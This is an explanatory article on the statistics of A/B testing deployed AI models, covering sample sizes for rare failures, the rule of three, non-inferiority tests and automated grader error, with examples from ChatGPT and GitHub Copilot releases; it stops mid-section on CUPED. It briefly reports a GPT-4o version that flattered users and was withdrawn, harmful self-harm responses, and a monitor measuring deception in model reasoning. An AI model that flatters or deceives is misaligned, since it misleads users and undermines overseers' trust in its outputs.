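# A/B tests of deployed AI models: the limits on detecting rare failures and long-term effects

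## How AI models are tested on live users

An A/B test randomly assigns live users to two versions of a product and compares the outcomes. Web companies were running such tests on search results and advertising years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. AI developers now use them to help decide whether a new version of a model should replace the current one. The treatment group gets the new model, while the control group stays on the current one. Both groups use the model as usual, for example to find recipes or debug code, and the company records the outcomes.

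A/B tests are good at detecting common effects that appear quickly. If a new model gives noticeably more annoying answers, a week of traffic from tens of thousands of people will usually show it. Failures that affect one user in a hundred thousand are much harder to detect, and so are harms that build up over months.

### A test from start to finish

Suppose a company has a chatbot with 100 million users and wants to release a new model (the figures are invented). It picks 100,000 users at random and randomly splits them into two groups of 50,000. Before the test starts, it decides to measure whether each user gives at least one thumbs-down. It also sets the experiment window, the period over which the test collects data, to one week.

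Under the old model, 2% of users give at least one thumbs-down in a week. This is the base rate, or how often the outcome occurs under the existing version. A base rate needs a unit, because 2% of users is different from 2% of messages.

When the week ends, 1,000 people in the control group (2.0%) and 1,150 in the treatment group (2.3%) have given a thumbs-down. The difference is 0.3 percentage points. Some difference would turn up even if the two models were identical, because by luck one group will contain more grumpy people than the other. The standard error measures how far luck alone typically moves the difference:

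√(0.020 × 0.980 / 50,000 + 0.023 × 0.977 / 50,000) ≈ 0.0009, or 0.09 percentage points

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured difference, so here it runs from about 0.12 to 0.48 points. If the company repeated the test many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true difference. This interval excludes zero, so the result is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The p-value, the probability that two identical models would produce a difference at least this large, is about 0.001.

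A test's power is the probability that it gives a significant result when a true difference of a given size exists. With 50,000 users per group, the power is about 90% for a rise from 2.0% to 2.3%, but only about 20% for a rise from 2.0% to 2.1%. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest difference the test would detect with a chosen power. At the conventional power of 80%, it is roughly a quarter of a percentage point for this test. Even this fairly large test would therefore usually miss a rise of 0.1 percentage points, which across 100 million users means another 100,000 dissatisfied people every week.

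In this example, the company would probably hold the model back unless it had improved something else a great deal. Real decisions depend on more than one number. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), written by the Microsoft teams behind Copilot, gives an unusually full account of such decisions. Copilot is an assistant that suggests edits while a programmer types, and the paper describes how the teams replaced three separate models with one in two stages, running live tests at each stage.

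The teams draw a small random fraction of eligible users of the VS Code editor and divide them equally between the versions. Most tests run for at least seven days, and some for 14, partly because programmers behave differently on different days of the week. The shortest ran for five days. The teams also check for sample ratio mismatch, where a group does not receive its intended share of users, a sign of a fault in the assignment. Before each test, they name the metrics they hope to improve and the guardrail metrics, which should not get worse. Guardrail metrics include how many suggestions people accept or dismiss and whether they accept suggestions on at least two different days.

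The first-stage model cut the time before a suggestion appears by 6.77% and the length of the model's output by 58.93%, with no statistically significant harm to the guardrails. In the second stage, the new model and its accompanying software changes reduced dismissed suggestions per user by 10.06%. This second result is less reliable than it looks because the teams don't adjust their p-values for the number of metrics they test. The scorecard has about a dozen metrics, and if each had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, at least one would occur in 46% of tests where nothing had changed. The teams acknowledge that the 10.06% result is no longer significant under a Bonferroni correction, a standard and rather strict adjustment for multiple comparisons.

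The teams accept a candidate only when it achieves its intended improvement without a statistically significant regression in the guardrails. They treat this as a minimum, and also delay a release when the results are too uncertain to rule out a regression or when colleagues trying the model find something unacceptable. This caution seems right, because a difference that isn't significant may mean either that the models are alike or that the test was too small to separate them. In the second stage, for instance, the amount of suggested code that programmers kept fell slightly but not significantly, and the teams cannot conclude from this that it stayed the same. They need to look at the width of the confidence interval, which gives the range of harm consistent with the data.

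### Why assign users at random?

Other changes can distort the simpler method of releasing a new model to everybody and comparing this week's thumbs-down rate with last week's. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list several such changes within a few weeks. On January 22, 2026, the company changed the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant, then one of the models in ChatGPT. On February 10 it updated the same model's response style. Three days later it retired the older GPT-4o, whose remaining users had to move to another model. A comparison of ratings from before and after February 10 would have reflected some mixture of these changes, the news and the school calendar.

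Random assignment means that these events affect both groups alike. It also balances the groups, on average, in traits that no company records, such as patience or a habit of rating things. The difference between the groups' results therefore reflects the effect of the new version plus chance variation, which the confidence interval accounts for.

In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026), Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren of the music service Spotify ask when language models could replace the human participants in an A/B test, which would be faster and cheaper. They conclude that a test on humans is correct by design, while a test on simulated people is correct only if certain assumptions hold, and that those assumptions are hardest to justify where the potential benefits of simulation are greatest.

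An A/B test shows the effect of a change only for the kind of users who were in the test, over the length of the test, and on the outcomes the company chose to measure. It also measures the combined effect of everything that differed between the groups, which may include more than the model. The Copilot teams found that one change to the editor software, which stopped ignored suggestions from reappearing, cut dismissals by 22.40% with the model held fixed. If they had tested that change only in combination with a new model, they might have attributed the drop to the model.

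### The checks that come before

A live test normally comes last, after a model has passed cheaper checks. OpenAI set out its own sequence for ChatGPT in May 2025, in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025):

- Offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed datasets covering mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality.
- Spot checks by experienced staff, who talk to the model at length and judge how it feels to use. The company calls these "vibe checks".
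- Safety evaluations. The ones that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, along with high-stakes topics such as suicide and health. OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress.
- A small A/B test, which OpenAI judged on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between responses shown side by side, and usage patterns.

Companies also use live tests to choose between candidate models. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that for an April 2025 update, OpenAI's engineers built many versions of GPT-4o, narrowed them to a handful using intelligence and safety evaluations, and then tested those on users. By then, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure inside the company. Microsoft's process for Copilot looks similar. The teams screen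 snapshots of the model, taken every 100 training steps, on 19 hand-picked cases. They test the snapshots that pass on four larger benchmarks, then give those that remain to staff and human evaluators. Only snapshots that pass all these stages reach a live test.

OpenAI has since added two checks to the sequence. Its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (November 2025) reports measuring undesired responses in sensitive conversations during the A/B test, which had previously served only to find out what people liked. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) describes a form of replay, done before any user meets the model, in which OpenAI gives the new model the openings of past real conversations and grades its next response.

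*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises what 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities agreed on at a day-long workshop. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and over 100,000 experiments a year. A typical experiment lasts between three days and three months, and most seem to fall toward the shorter end. A 2019 paper cited in the report, covering 13 organisations, found that most experiments lasted two weeks or less. The length depends largely on what users do on the platform. A social media company may learn enough in under a week, while a travel site has to wait for people to book. At least seven platforms run some tests of a single feature for three months or longer, and Airbnb's pricing experiments typically take four months.

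These figures are mostly for feeds, shops and streaming services. Sigerson and colleagues suggest only that chatbots may face a similar problem. Copilot's tests of five to 14 days fit the pattern, but it is hard to tell whether ChatGPT's do, because neither the May 2025 post nor the GPT-5.1 card gives the length of a test or the number of users in it.

The workshop participants said that the outcomes their companies care about most take quarters or years to appear. No company can run every experiment that long, so they run short ones and extrapolate. They treat the results as one of several inputs when deciding whether to launch.

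### Three questions to ask of a test result

An A/B test can be too small to detect a rare failure. If the invented test, with 50,000 users in each group, tracked a failure that affects one user in 100,000 each week instead of thumbs-down ratings, the control group would have half a case a week on average. If the new model doubled the rate, the treatment group would average one case a week, but in more than a third of weeks it would have none. No statistical method can reliably detect the doubling from so few cases. OpenAI had this difficulty with GPT-5.1. It warned that undesired responses in sensitive situations were so rare, and its A/B tests so small, that the measurements had "wide error bars".

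The textbook chapter *Measuring Long-Term Treatment Effects* (2020) warns that some effects take months or years to accumulate. A short test limits what a company can measure as well as how much data it collects. To judge a suggestion, the Copilot teams count how much of the code a programmer has kept 30 seconds and five minutes after accepting it. This is a sensible measure of whether the suggestion fitted, but it would miss a bug that surfaces in the following month.

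Adding users or weeks to an A/B test does not help if the test doesn't measure the harm. During Copilot's first stage, staff noticed that the model sometimes wrote the right code in the wrong place, often a line or a few lines off. Neither the benchmarks nor the live experiments had captured this, so the teams built a new set of test cases around such failures. OpenAI's A/B tests had a similar gap in April 2025, when users liked a version of GPT-4o that the company withdrew within days because it was excessively flattering. Ratings and return visits are poor ways to detect flattery, since flattery can raise both.

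Even when a live experiment measures harmful responses directly, its results can differ from those of simulated tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor on self-harm in long simulated conversations, which OpenAI had deliberately made adversarial. But OpenAI observed no increase in undesirable responses on self-harm in the live experiment. Its *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) had reported the same mismatch for a different model in March. Both times, OpenAI promised to keep monitoring after launch and to investigate the discrepancy.

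One explanation is that the simulations are much harsher than ordinary use, and the weakness they exposed rarely matters in practice. The other is that the weakness matters for a very small number of people, and the live test was too small or too short to detect it. OpenAI said it saw no increase but gave no confidence interval or number of users, so an outsider cannot tell which explanation is right.

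## How many users it takes to detect a rare failure

Before starting an A/B test, a company can calculate how many users it needs. The calculation requires the failure's base rate, the smallest increase the company wants to detect, and how often it will accept a wrong result.

Suppose that during the test a share p1 of users meet a failure at least once under the old model, and a share p2 under the new one. Each group contains n users. The number needed follows in four steps:

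1. For one user the failure either happens or doesn't, and an outcome of this kind has a variance of p(1 − p). The failure rate across n independent users has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The two groups contain different people, so the variances add, and the standard error of the difference is √([p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / n).
2. At the 5% two-sided level, the measured difference is significant if it is larger than 1.96 standard errors.
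3. Luck scatters the measured difference around the true one, roughly along a normal (bell-shaped) curve. About 80% of a normal curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. For 80% power, the true difference must therefore be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors.
4. Setting p2 − p1 equal to 2.80 standard errors, squaring both sides and solving for n gives the number of users per group:

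n ≈ 7.85 × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p2 − p1)²

Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023) give an almost identical formula in *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*. They also give the rule of thumb that many engineers use instead, which is 16 times the variance of one user's outcome, divided by the square of the difference.

The table shows how many users each group needs. The last row gives the number of failures the company should expect in a test of that size.

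| Base rate | To detect a doubling | To detect a 50% rise | To detect a 10% rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2,300 | 7,700 | 163,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 235,000 | 785,000 | 16.5 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 24 million | 78 million | 1.65 billion |
| Failures expected (control, treatment) | about 24 and 47 | about 78 and 118 | about 1,650 and 1,810 |

A large AI company can find 235,000 users per group fairly easily, but finding 16.5 million is much harder. Detecting a 10% rise in a one-in-a-million failure would take 3.3 billion people across the two groups, well over a third of the world's population. Rises that a test can't detect can still matter. If a failure affects 1 in 10,000 of a chatbot's 100 million weekly users, a 10% rise would affect another 1,000 people every week.

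Other calculators give slightly different answers. For a rise from 1% to 1.1%, *The Low Base Rate Problem* (Miller, 2014) gives 157,697 users per group, compared with 163,000 in the table, because Miller's calculator sets the significance threshold from the control group's variance alone. This difference matters much less than the uncertainty about the base rate, which a company usually has to estimate from its own traffic, as OpenAI does when it publishes prevalence estimates.

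### Why the number of failures matters most

When a failure is rare, 1 − p is so close to 1 that it drops out of the formula. If r is the relative rise (1 for a doubling, 0.1 for a 10% rise), what remains is:

n × p1 ≈ 7.85 × (2 + r) / r²

The left side is the number of failures expected in the control group, and the right side doesn't contain the base rate. Detecting a doubling of the failure rate takes about 24 failures in the control group and 47 in the treatment group, whether the two groups total 4,600 users or 47 million.

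Counts of rare, independent events follow a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its average. With 23.5 failures expected in one group and 47 in the other, the expected difference is 23.5 and its standard deviation is √70.5, or 8.4. The difference is therefore 2.80 standard errors, as in step 3. If the counts were half as large, the expected difference would also halve, but its standard deviation would fall by only 30%.

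Najmi's *Variance and significance in large-scale online services* describes the same problem at Google, where an experiment can be "data-rich but information-poor". Najmi measures the information in one observation by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the average. A higher coefficient means less information per observation. It is 0.047 for the heights of American women and about 100 for a failure that affects one user in 10,000. Most users in the test have no failure, and each of them adds very little information.

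Adding users to an A/B test makes a rare failure easier to detect mainly because it adds failures. *Do more observations bring more information in rare events?* (Huang, Wang and Zhu, 2025) reports simulated tests of whether a measurement was related to a rare event. When the number of events stayed at 100 while the total sample grew from 200 to 2,000, power (the chance of detecting the relationship) levelled off well short of 100%. When events made up half of every sample, power quickly approached 100% as the sample grew.

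It makes sense to plan a test in the same order. *Designing Experiments to Measure Incrementality on Facebook* (2018) first calculates how many purchases or other conversions the control group must produce for 80% power, then divides by the conversion rate to find the audience size. A company worried about a harmful response can likewise start from the 24 failures and divide by the failure rate to find the number of users.

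### When the counts are too small for a normal curve

For rare failures, a sample must be far larger than 30 before its average follows a normal curve, despite the common advice, repeated by Zhou and colleagues, that 30 is generally enough. Among a million users, a one-in-a-million failure occurs once on average and has a 37% chance of not occurring at all, so the number of failures doesn't follow a bell curve even roughly. A sensible habit is to distrust the normal approximation whenever the expected number of failures in either group is below about ten.

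The usual replacement is an exact test. If the groups are the same size and the two models are equally prone to a failure, each case has a 50% chance of appearing in the treatment group. With five failures, the chance that all of them fall in the same group is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.25%, so even a split this lopsided is not significant at the 5% level. With six, the chance is 3.1%, which is significant. A test with fewer than six failures in total therefore can't reach significance at that level, however many users took part. The treatment group needs at least eight failures if the control group has one, and at least ten if it has two.

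In the earlier example of a one-in-100,000 failure that doubles, the two groups of 50,000 should together produce 1.5 failures on average. The chance of getting six or more is under half of 1%, so the power is even lower. The normal approximation puts the power at about 6%.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) recommends a closely related method for detecting whether a language model has deteriorated. Both versions of the model answer the same questions, and the exact one-sided McNemar test uses only the questions where one version succeeds and the other fails. An A/B test can't pair results this way, because each user interacts with only one of the models.

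### Failures that never appear in the test

If nobody has ever seen a failure, there is no base rate to put into the formula, but a test that finds none still gives an upper bound on the rate. If the true rate is p, the chance that none of n users encounters the failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is close to e^(−np). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance equals 5%, since any higher rate would make a result of zero failures even less likely. Solving e^(−np) = 0.05 gives np = 2.996, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

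In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded fellow surgeons of the rule of three when some were reporting no deaths, or even no complications, in their series of the newly popular keyhole operations. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) makes a similar point about AI models, noting that 2,000 sampled outputs typically contain no failure, "but zero is not a rate". By the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as 1 in 667. Even if a test on 50,000 users finds no failures, the rate could be up to 6 in 100,000, or 6,000 people a week at a chatbot with 100 million weekly users.

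Suppose a new model causes a serious failure in one user in 10 million, and the company tests it on a million users. The expected number of cases is 0.1, so the chance of seeing none is e^(−0.1), about 90%. If the company then releases the model to a billion people, about 100 will experience the failure. The company would have needed about 30 million people in the treatment group to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case before the release.

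*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also multiplies rate by volume to project failures at deployment scale, as a first approximation that leaves out correlated and adversarial use. This may well be optimistic, because people call a deployed model more often and on more varied inputs than its testers did, as *PosteriorBench* (2026) points out.

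In the million-user test, the upper bound is 3 in a million, or 3,000 cases among a billion users, while the true number is 100. The bound is the highest rate consistent with the data, so it makes a poor forecast. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) warns that using 95% upper bounds in later calculations as a precaution may backfire. For instance, a company that ranked its risks by these bounds would put its least-tested failures at the top, whatever else it knew about them. The article recommends a Bayesian approach, which starts with an honest estimate based on everything already known and updates it with the test results.

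Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a test that finds no harmful answers should shift the odds between a given harm rate and half that rate. The test uses 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a well-known set of harmful requests. If the higher rate is 1 in 100, a clean result cuts the odds in its favour by a factor of about 14. If it is 1 in 1,000, the odds fall by only 23%, and if it is 1 in 100,000, by about a quarter of 1%. By the same arithmetic, finding no cases in the million-user test lowers the odds that the rate is 1 in 10 million rather than 1 in 20 million by about 5%.

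Zero cases may also mean that nobody looked properly. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how many patients a study followed, for how long, and how thoroughly it searched for harm. If an automated grader misses half of all failures, for example, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles to 6/n.

Offline, researchers can measure a rare failure with fewer samples by making it more common. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate* describes reversing the change that fine-tuning made to a model's output probabilities, and continuing past the original model, until the failure is common enough to measure. The method then estimates the failure's rate in the fine-tuned model. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that some queries produce a harmful output only after 10,000 or more samples. It combines steering the model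 with standard rare-event statistics, and reports needing 5% of the samples that plain sampling would take. These methods estimate what a model does on prompts the researchers choose. A live test can't make failures more common, because it has to use the prompts that users send and the model exactly as the company intends to release it.

### What raises the number of users needed

The formula assumes that every observation is independent. Messages from the same user are not. Someone who asks about medication on Monday may well ask again on Tuesday, and a conversation that has gone wrong tends to stay wrong. If each user sends m messages, and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, the variance is larger than it would be for independent messages by a factor known as the design effect:

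design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 20 messages per user and a correlation of only 0.05 between messages from the same user, the design effect is 1.95. A million messages from 50,000 users therefore provide about as much information as 513,000 independent ones.

Zhou and colleagues found in simulations that ignoring this correlation could raise the false positive rate from the intended 5% to between 8% and 26%, with the highest rate at 20 sessions per user. They also describe a real experiment that seemed to need one week under the standard calculation but needed four once they allowed for the correlation.

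When failures are rare, a single user can decide the result. Suppose a grader flags 60 messages in the treatment group and 30 in the control group. If the messages were independent, this would be strong evidence of harm, with a p-value of about 0.002. But if 40 of the 60 came from one person's very long conversation, the treatment group has at most 21 affected users, and the control group may have more. The simplest fix is to count affected users instead of messages, because the company randomised by user. This count treats a user with one bad response the same as a user with forty, so someone should review users with many bad responses separately.

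Correlation also limits what a company gains by running the test for longer. Li and Yu (2024), in *Setting the duration of online A/B experiments*, studied 500 experiments at YouTube. Fourteen days of data gave a confidence interval for app crashes that was 58% narrower than one day's. With new users every day it would have been 73% narrower. They give a formula for the width after T days, relative to the width after one day:

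√(1/T + ρ(T − 1)/T)

Here ρ is the correlation between the same user's results on different days. The crash figures imply a ρ of about 0.11, which makes 14 days with the same people worth fewer than six days with new ones. The interval can never shrink below √ρ, about a third of its first-day width, however long the test runs. For a fixed amount of traffic, more people are at least as good as more days. (This is purely about precision. Some harms take weeks to appear, and no number of extra people will reveal them on day one.)

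Companies often have a good reason to keep the treatment group small, since a new model might be harmful, but a small group also makes the harm harder to detect. If a company puts 1% of a million test users on the new model and the failure rates are similar, the comparison is about as precise as an even split of 40,000 users. Precision falls in the same way when most users get the new model and only a small holdback group stays on the old one.

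Enlarging the control group has diminishing returns. Zhou and colleagues calculate that a test finishes 25% sooner if the control group is twice the size of the treatment group, and 37.5% sooner if it is four times the size. They advise against going further. If the new model doubles the rate of a failure, the treatment group contributes two-thirds of the variance in an evenly split test, so even an infinitely large control group would reduce the number of people needed in the treatment group by only a third. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the treatment group would still need 157,000 people.

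Testing for many types of failure at once also raises the number of users needed, if the company corrects for running multiple tests. With 20 failure types, the Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by 20, to 0.25% for each type. The 1.96 in the derivation becomes 3.02, and the test needs 1.9 times as many users. Detecting a doubling of the failure rate from 1 in 10,000 then requires about 448,000 users per group.

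If the company applies the correction without adding users, the power for each failure type drops from 80% to 41%. The company gets fewer false alarms but misses more than half of the real doublings, which is often a bad tradeoff for a safety test.

Whether a company should correct for testing several metrics depends on how it will use the results. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) explains this and describes the rules that Spotify uses. If a good result on any one of several metrics is enough to justify a release, each metric adds a chance of a false positive, and the company should use a stricter significance level. If every guardrail metric has to pass its own test, each one adds a chance that a good product will fail, and the company should raise the power instead. With ten independent guardrails at 80% power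 each, a harmless change passes all ten less than 11% of the time. Raising the power of each to 98% brings that figure to at least 80%, but takes about twice as many users.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean safe

In a test with 50,000 users per group, a failure that affects 1 in 10,000 users should occur about five times in the group using the old model. If the new model doubles the rate, the other group should have about ten cases. An exact test will find a significant difference only about one time in five.

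The confidence interval shows the problem more clearly than the p-value. If each group has five failures, the 95% interval for the ratio of the two failure rates runs from 0.23 to 4.3, so the new model could have cut the failure rate by three-quarters or more than quadrupled it. Labelling errors make a reassuring result even more likely. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024), in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, note that in drug studies, random misclassification of outcomes tends to pull the measured effect towards zero.

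An ordinary significance test assumes that the models are equally safe and rejects that assumption only when the evidence against it is strong. Tests with few users seldom produce strong evidence. A company that releases any model without a "significant regression" therefore has a perverse incentive to run smaller tests, because they are less likely to block a release.

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The company first chooses a margin, the largest rise in the failure rate that it would tolerate. It then assumes that the new model is worse by at least that much, and releases the model only if the data contradict the assumption. In practice it calculates a 95% confidence interval for the difference and checks that the upper end is below the margin. (This amounts to a one-sided test at 2.5%. Some companies use 5%.)

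If the models are in fact equally safe, the number of users needed in each group for 80% power is:

n ≈ 7.85 × 2p(1 − p) / margin²

For a base rate of 1 in 10,000 and a margin of 5 in 100,000 (a 50% rise), this comes to about 628,000 users per group. The test with five cases in each group would fail badly, because its interval, even using the rough normal approximation, extends to a rise of 12 in 100,000. From the same data as before, the company would now have to conclude that it doesn't know enough to rule out a 50% rise.

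*Beyond Point Estimates* (2026), which develops non-inferiority tests for predictive models, recommends using knowledge of the subject to choose a margin below which differences don't matter in practice. For a harmful failure, a margin as small as 5 in 100,000 still allows 5,000 more affected people a week across 100 million users, and a company may not want to put that number in writing. With an ordinary test the company would still be tolerating some rise, because every test has a minimum detectable effect, but it could avoid working out how large that rise is.

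Non-inferiority tests can let the failure rate climb when a company releases new models frequently. If ten releases in a row each raise the failure rate by 10%, and each passes because the margin is wider than that, the final rate is 2.6 times the original. The company can prevent this by measuring the margin from a fixed reference rate instead of from the previous model's rate.

Spotify combines the two kinds of test. According to Schultzberg and colleagues, it recommends a release only if at least one success metric improves significantly, every guardrail passes a non-inferiority test, no metric gets significantly worse, and checks on the experiment itself find no problems. This is stricter than the Copilot teams' minimum, which required only that no guardrail show a significant regression. For a one-in-a-million failure, however, a non-inferiority test with a 50% margin would need about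 63 million users per group. A company without that many users can't use an A/B test to show that the new model is acceptable and will need other evidence.

### How severity should change the error rates

The 5% significance level and 80% power are conventions. Under them, if two models are equally safe, a company will wrongly conclude that the new one is worse 2.5% of the time. If the new model actually doubles the failure rate, the company will miss this 20% of the time, which is eight times the false alarm rate. That ratio may be reasonable for clumsy formatting, but it is hard to defend for responses that encourage self-harm, where a false alarm causes a few weeks' delay and a miss could lead to deaths.

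The company can reduce misses without adding users if it accepts more false alarms. To detect a doubling of the failure rate from 1 in 10,000, a one-sided test needs about 185,000 users per group, either at the 5% level with 80% power or at the 20% level with 95% power. The second option has four times as many false alarms and a quarter as many misses.

Which is better depends on the stakes. Suppose that one candidate model in ten really does double the failure rate, and that releasing such a model does 100 times as much damage as delaying a safe one (both figures are invented). Counting a delay as one unit, the expected cost of errors per test is:

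- at 5% significance and 80% power, 0.1 × 0.20 × 100 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 2.05
- at 20% significance and 95% power, 0.1 × 0.05 × 100 + 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.68

The looser threshold cuts the number of users needed by two-thirds. A company can't use it for every type of failure, because checking 20 independent types at the 20% level would produce at least one false alarm in almost 99% of tests, and staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms. It seems better to use it only for a few of the most serious failures, and to respond to an alarm by reading the conversations and extending the test before deciding whether to reject the model.

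Waiting for statistical significance makes little sense for the gravest failures. Kaur calculates that in a test with 100,000 independent trials, one observed failure is stronger evidence than a clean result if the harm rate is below about 7 in a million. A failure that testers can reproduce also proves that the model is capable of it, whereas no number of clean results can rule it out. Although one case in the treatment group and none in the control group gives a p-value of 1, the weakest possible result, the company should still find out what happened in that conversation.

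## Measuring rare failures with automated graders and replayed conversations

A test with hundreds of thousands of users produces far more conversations than staff can read, so companies find failures with automated graders, which are models or classifiers that label whether each conversation shows a given failure. The sample sizes calculated so far assume that every label is correct. But when a failure is rare, even a grader with a very low false alarm rate can flag more conversations wrongly than correctly.

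OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.07% of active ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. For a chatbot with 100 million weekly users, these rates would mean 70,000 and 150,000 people. It also estimates that about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.05% contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

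These percentages count users, and the model fails only when it responds badly to one of them, so failures are rarer still. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut undesired responses in live mental health conversations by 65%, but did not give the rate before or after the update.

OpenAI warned that because the events are so uncommon, small differences in measurement can change the numbers significantly. One such difference is where graders draw the line between good and bad responses. Clinicians who rated model responses for OpenAI agreed on whether a response was desirable only 71–77% of the time. If every response has a correct label and the clinicians err independently, 74% agreement means that each is right about 85% of the time, and a majority vote of three would be right about 94% of the time. The cases were difficult, and the clinicians would probably agree more often on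 ordinary ones. Still, a company can't establish that a grader is 99.9% accurate if its experts disagree about a quarter of the answers.

Large changes in more common failures are much easier to measure. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that in early A/B tests, sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily) was 69% less prevalent with GPT-5 than with the latest GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less prevalent among paid users. These figures came from a random sample of responses. Measuring sycophancy was an improvement on the April 2025 tests, which did not measure flattery. The card gives neither the underlying rates nor a confidence interval, but detecting a fall this large doesn't take much data. If sycophancy affected 1% of GPT-4o's responses, about 2,100 independent responses per group would be enough to detect a 69% fall.

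### When most of a grader's flags are wrong

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of real failures that a grader flags. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it does not flag. Precision is the share of its flags that are real failures.

Suppose a failure affects 0.07% of users in a week, and the grader has 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity. Among a million users:

- 700 meet the failure, and the grader flags 630 of them.
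- 999,300 don't, and the grader flags 999 of them by mistake.

Only 630 of the 1,629 flags are correct, a precision of 39%. A company that counted every flag as a failure would report a failure rate of 0.16%, more than twice the true rate. If a new model doubled the failure rate, the number of correct flags would double while false flags would stay about the same, so total flags would rise by only 39%.

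False flags are about equally common in both groups, so on average they cancel out when the groups are compared. But they add chance variation, so detecting the doubling takes 2.3 times as many users as it would with a perfect grader. The table shows how quickly the required number of users grows as specificity falls.

| Grader | Share of flags that are correct | Users per group to detect a doubling |
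|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 34,000 |
| 90% sensitivity, 99.99% specificity | 86% | 41,000 |
| 90% sensitivity, 99.9% specificity | 39% | 77,000 |
| 90% sensitivity, 99% specificity | 6% | 437,000 |

The table assumes the grader labels each user once. If it instead labels each of 20 messages per user, with independent errors and 99.9% specificity per message, it will wrongly flag about 2% of users. To reach 99.9% specificity per user, it would need about 99.995% per message.

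The simplest remedy is for people to read the flagged conversations. If reviewers removed every false flag, the test in the example would need about 37,000 users per group, and the reviewers would read only about 145 conversations. They shouldn't know which model wrote the responses, since that could influence borderline decisions.

Precision also changes when the failure becomes more or less common, so a single figure can mislead. The GPT-5 card describes a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of deception. It flagged about 4.8% of responses from the older o3 model and 2.1% of those from gpt-5-thinking, a fall of 56%. On an internal set of deceptive and honest conversations, OpenAI estimated the monitor's precision at 81% and its recall at 84%. If that precision held for o3's responses, and the monitor missed deceptive responses and wrongly flagged honest ones at the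 same rates for both models, its precision on gpt-5-thinking would be only about 55%. Deception would then have fallen by about 70%, more than the 56% fall in flagged responses suggests.

A company can also correct the flag rate arithmetically. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the classic correction, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

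In the example, this gives (0.001629 + 0.999 − 1) / 0.899 = 0.0007, or 0.07%, which is the correct rate. But the result depends heavily on the assumed specificity. If the company assumes 99.9% and the grader's specificity is 99.85%, the corrected rate is 0.126%, which is 80% too high. To measure a specificity of 99.9% to within 0.01 percentage points, people would have to label about 384,000 harmless cases. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable for a weak grader, because the denominator is then close to zero.

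Reusing one correction for several models works only if the grader makes the same errors on all of them, which may well be false. Suppose the new model writes more warmly, and this alone raises false flags from 0.10% to 0.13% of users. The corrected failure rate would appear to rise by nearly 50%, even though the real rate had not changed. Adding users would only make the false result more statistically significant. The company therefore has to check the grader separately on each model's responses.

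The importance of missed failures depends on how common the failure is. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe a system at Pinterest that estimates how often users see posts that break its rules. They found that false positives are the main danger when violations are rare. If 0.1% of views are violations, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the flags wrong. They therefore tune the grader's prompt to minimise false positives while keeping recall acceptable.

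*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes the opposite problem in agents that handle customers' transactions, where the automated judge caught only about 20% of failures. In an illustrative calculation, if a judge this weak flagged one case in ten, the true failure rate would be 29–56%. If it flagged nothing, no correction could recover the true rate.

### Getting more from a live test

Web companies have a standard way to make an A/B test more precise without adding users. CUPED (controlled-experiment using pre-experiment data) adjusts each user's result for how that user behaved before the test. The adjusted result is:

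result − θ × (past behaviour − average past behaviour)

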